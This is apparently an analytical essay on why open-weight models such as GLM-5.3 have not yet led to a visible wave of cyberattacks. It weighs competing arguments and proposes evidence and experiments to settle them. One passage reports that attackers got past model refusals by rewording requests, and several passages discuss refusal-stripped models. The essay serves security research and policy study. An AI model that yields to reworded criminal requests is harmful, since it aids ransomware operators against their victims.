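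In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe disagrees that a shortage of particular skills will hold criminals back. He argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, and that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. Whether he or Lambert is closer to the truth depends on how many steps of an attack AI improves. If an attack needs five steps and each works 60% of the time, it succeeds about 8% of the time. Raising one step to 90% increases that to 12%, while raising all five increases it to 59%. GLM-5.3 succeeded in three of 13 simulated attacks, which suggests that current open-weight models can sometimes complete an attack but can't yet do so reliably.

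Another explanation is that attackers don't need to strip a model. The ransomware partners reworded their requests, and Epoch AI's researchers got everything they wanted from GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it. This explanation has the strongest direct support, and it fits the small number of known attacks with stripped models. Attackers' needs could change if providers get better at refusing disguised requests and closing criminals' accounts, because more attackers would then have a reason to run their own models.

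Defenders use capable models too. Lambert thinks the main response to the new models has been a huge effort to find and fix flaws, and the 10,000 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview users found support this. He also takes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the people who respond to cyberattacks are under strain as a sign that the system is working, but the strain could equally mean that attacks are increasing faster than companies can handle them.

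Prompting and slow investigations seem to explain most of the gap for now. Many smaller crimes could be going unnoticed because logs are missing, but that explains the absence of a visible disaster less convincingly.

### Evidence that would tell these explanations apart

Seized computers and exposed servers could show whether attackers commonly use stripped models in private, because they contain the attackers' own records. The ransomware server is only one example. If police and security companies examined 20 such machines and found no stripped models, the share of attackers using them would probably be below 14%. This estimate assumes the 20 machines were typical, which is doubtful because criminals careful enough to run their own models may also be less likely to leave a server exposed.

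If slow investigation is the reason, security companies should keep linking attacks from September and October 2026 to GLM-5.3 well into 2027. If they examine those attacks thoroughly and still find few links, Lambert's argument will be much stronger than it was in October.

Researchers could test how much skill and prompting matter in one experiment by asking people with little hacking experience to attack a defended test network. One group would use a stripped copy of GLM-5.3, another the unmodified model, and a third a commercial chatbot and a search engine. If the first group did no better than the second, removing refusals would add little risk beyond that of publishing the weights. If all three groups failed at the same stage, they would lack something that none of these tools provides.

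Defenders should prevent more harm in some industries than in others, because some patch much faster. If fast patching is limiting the harm, losses should rise first among organizations that patch slowly. If attackers just haven't learned to use the new models, losses should stay about the same among both fast and slow patchers until they do.
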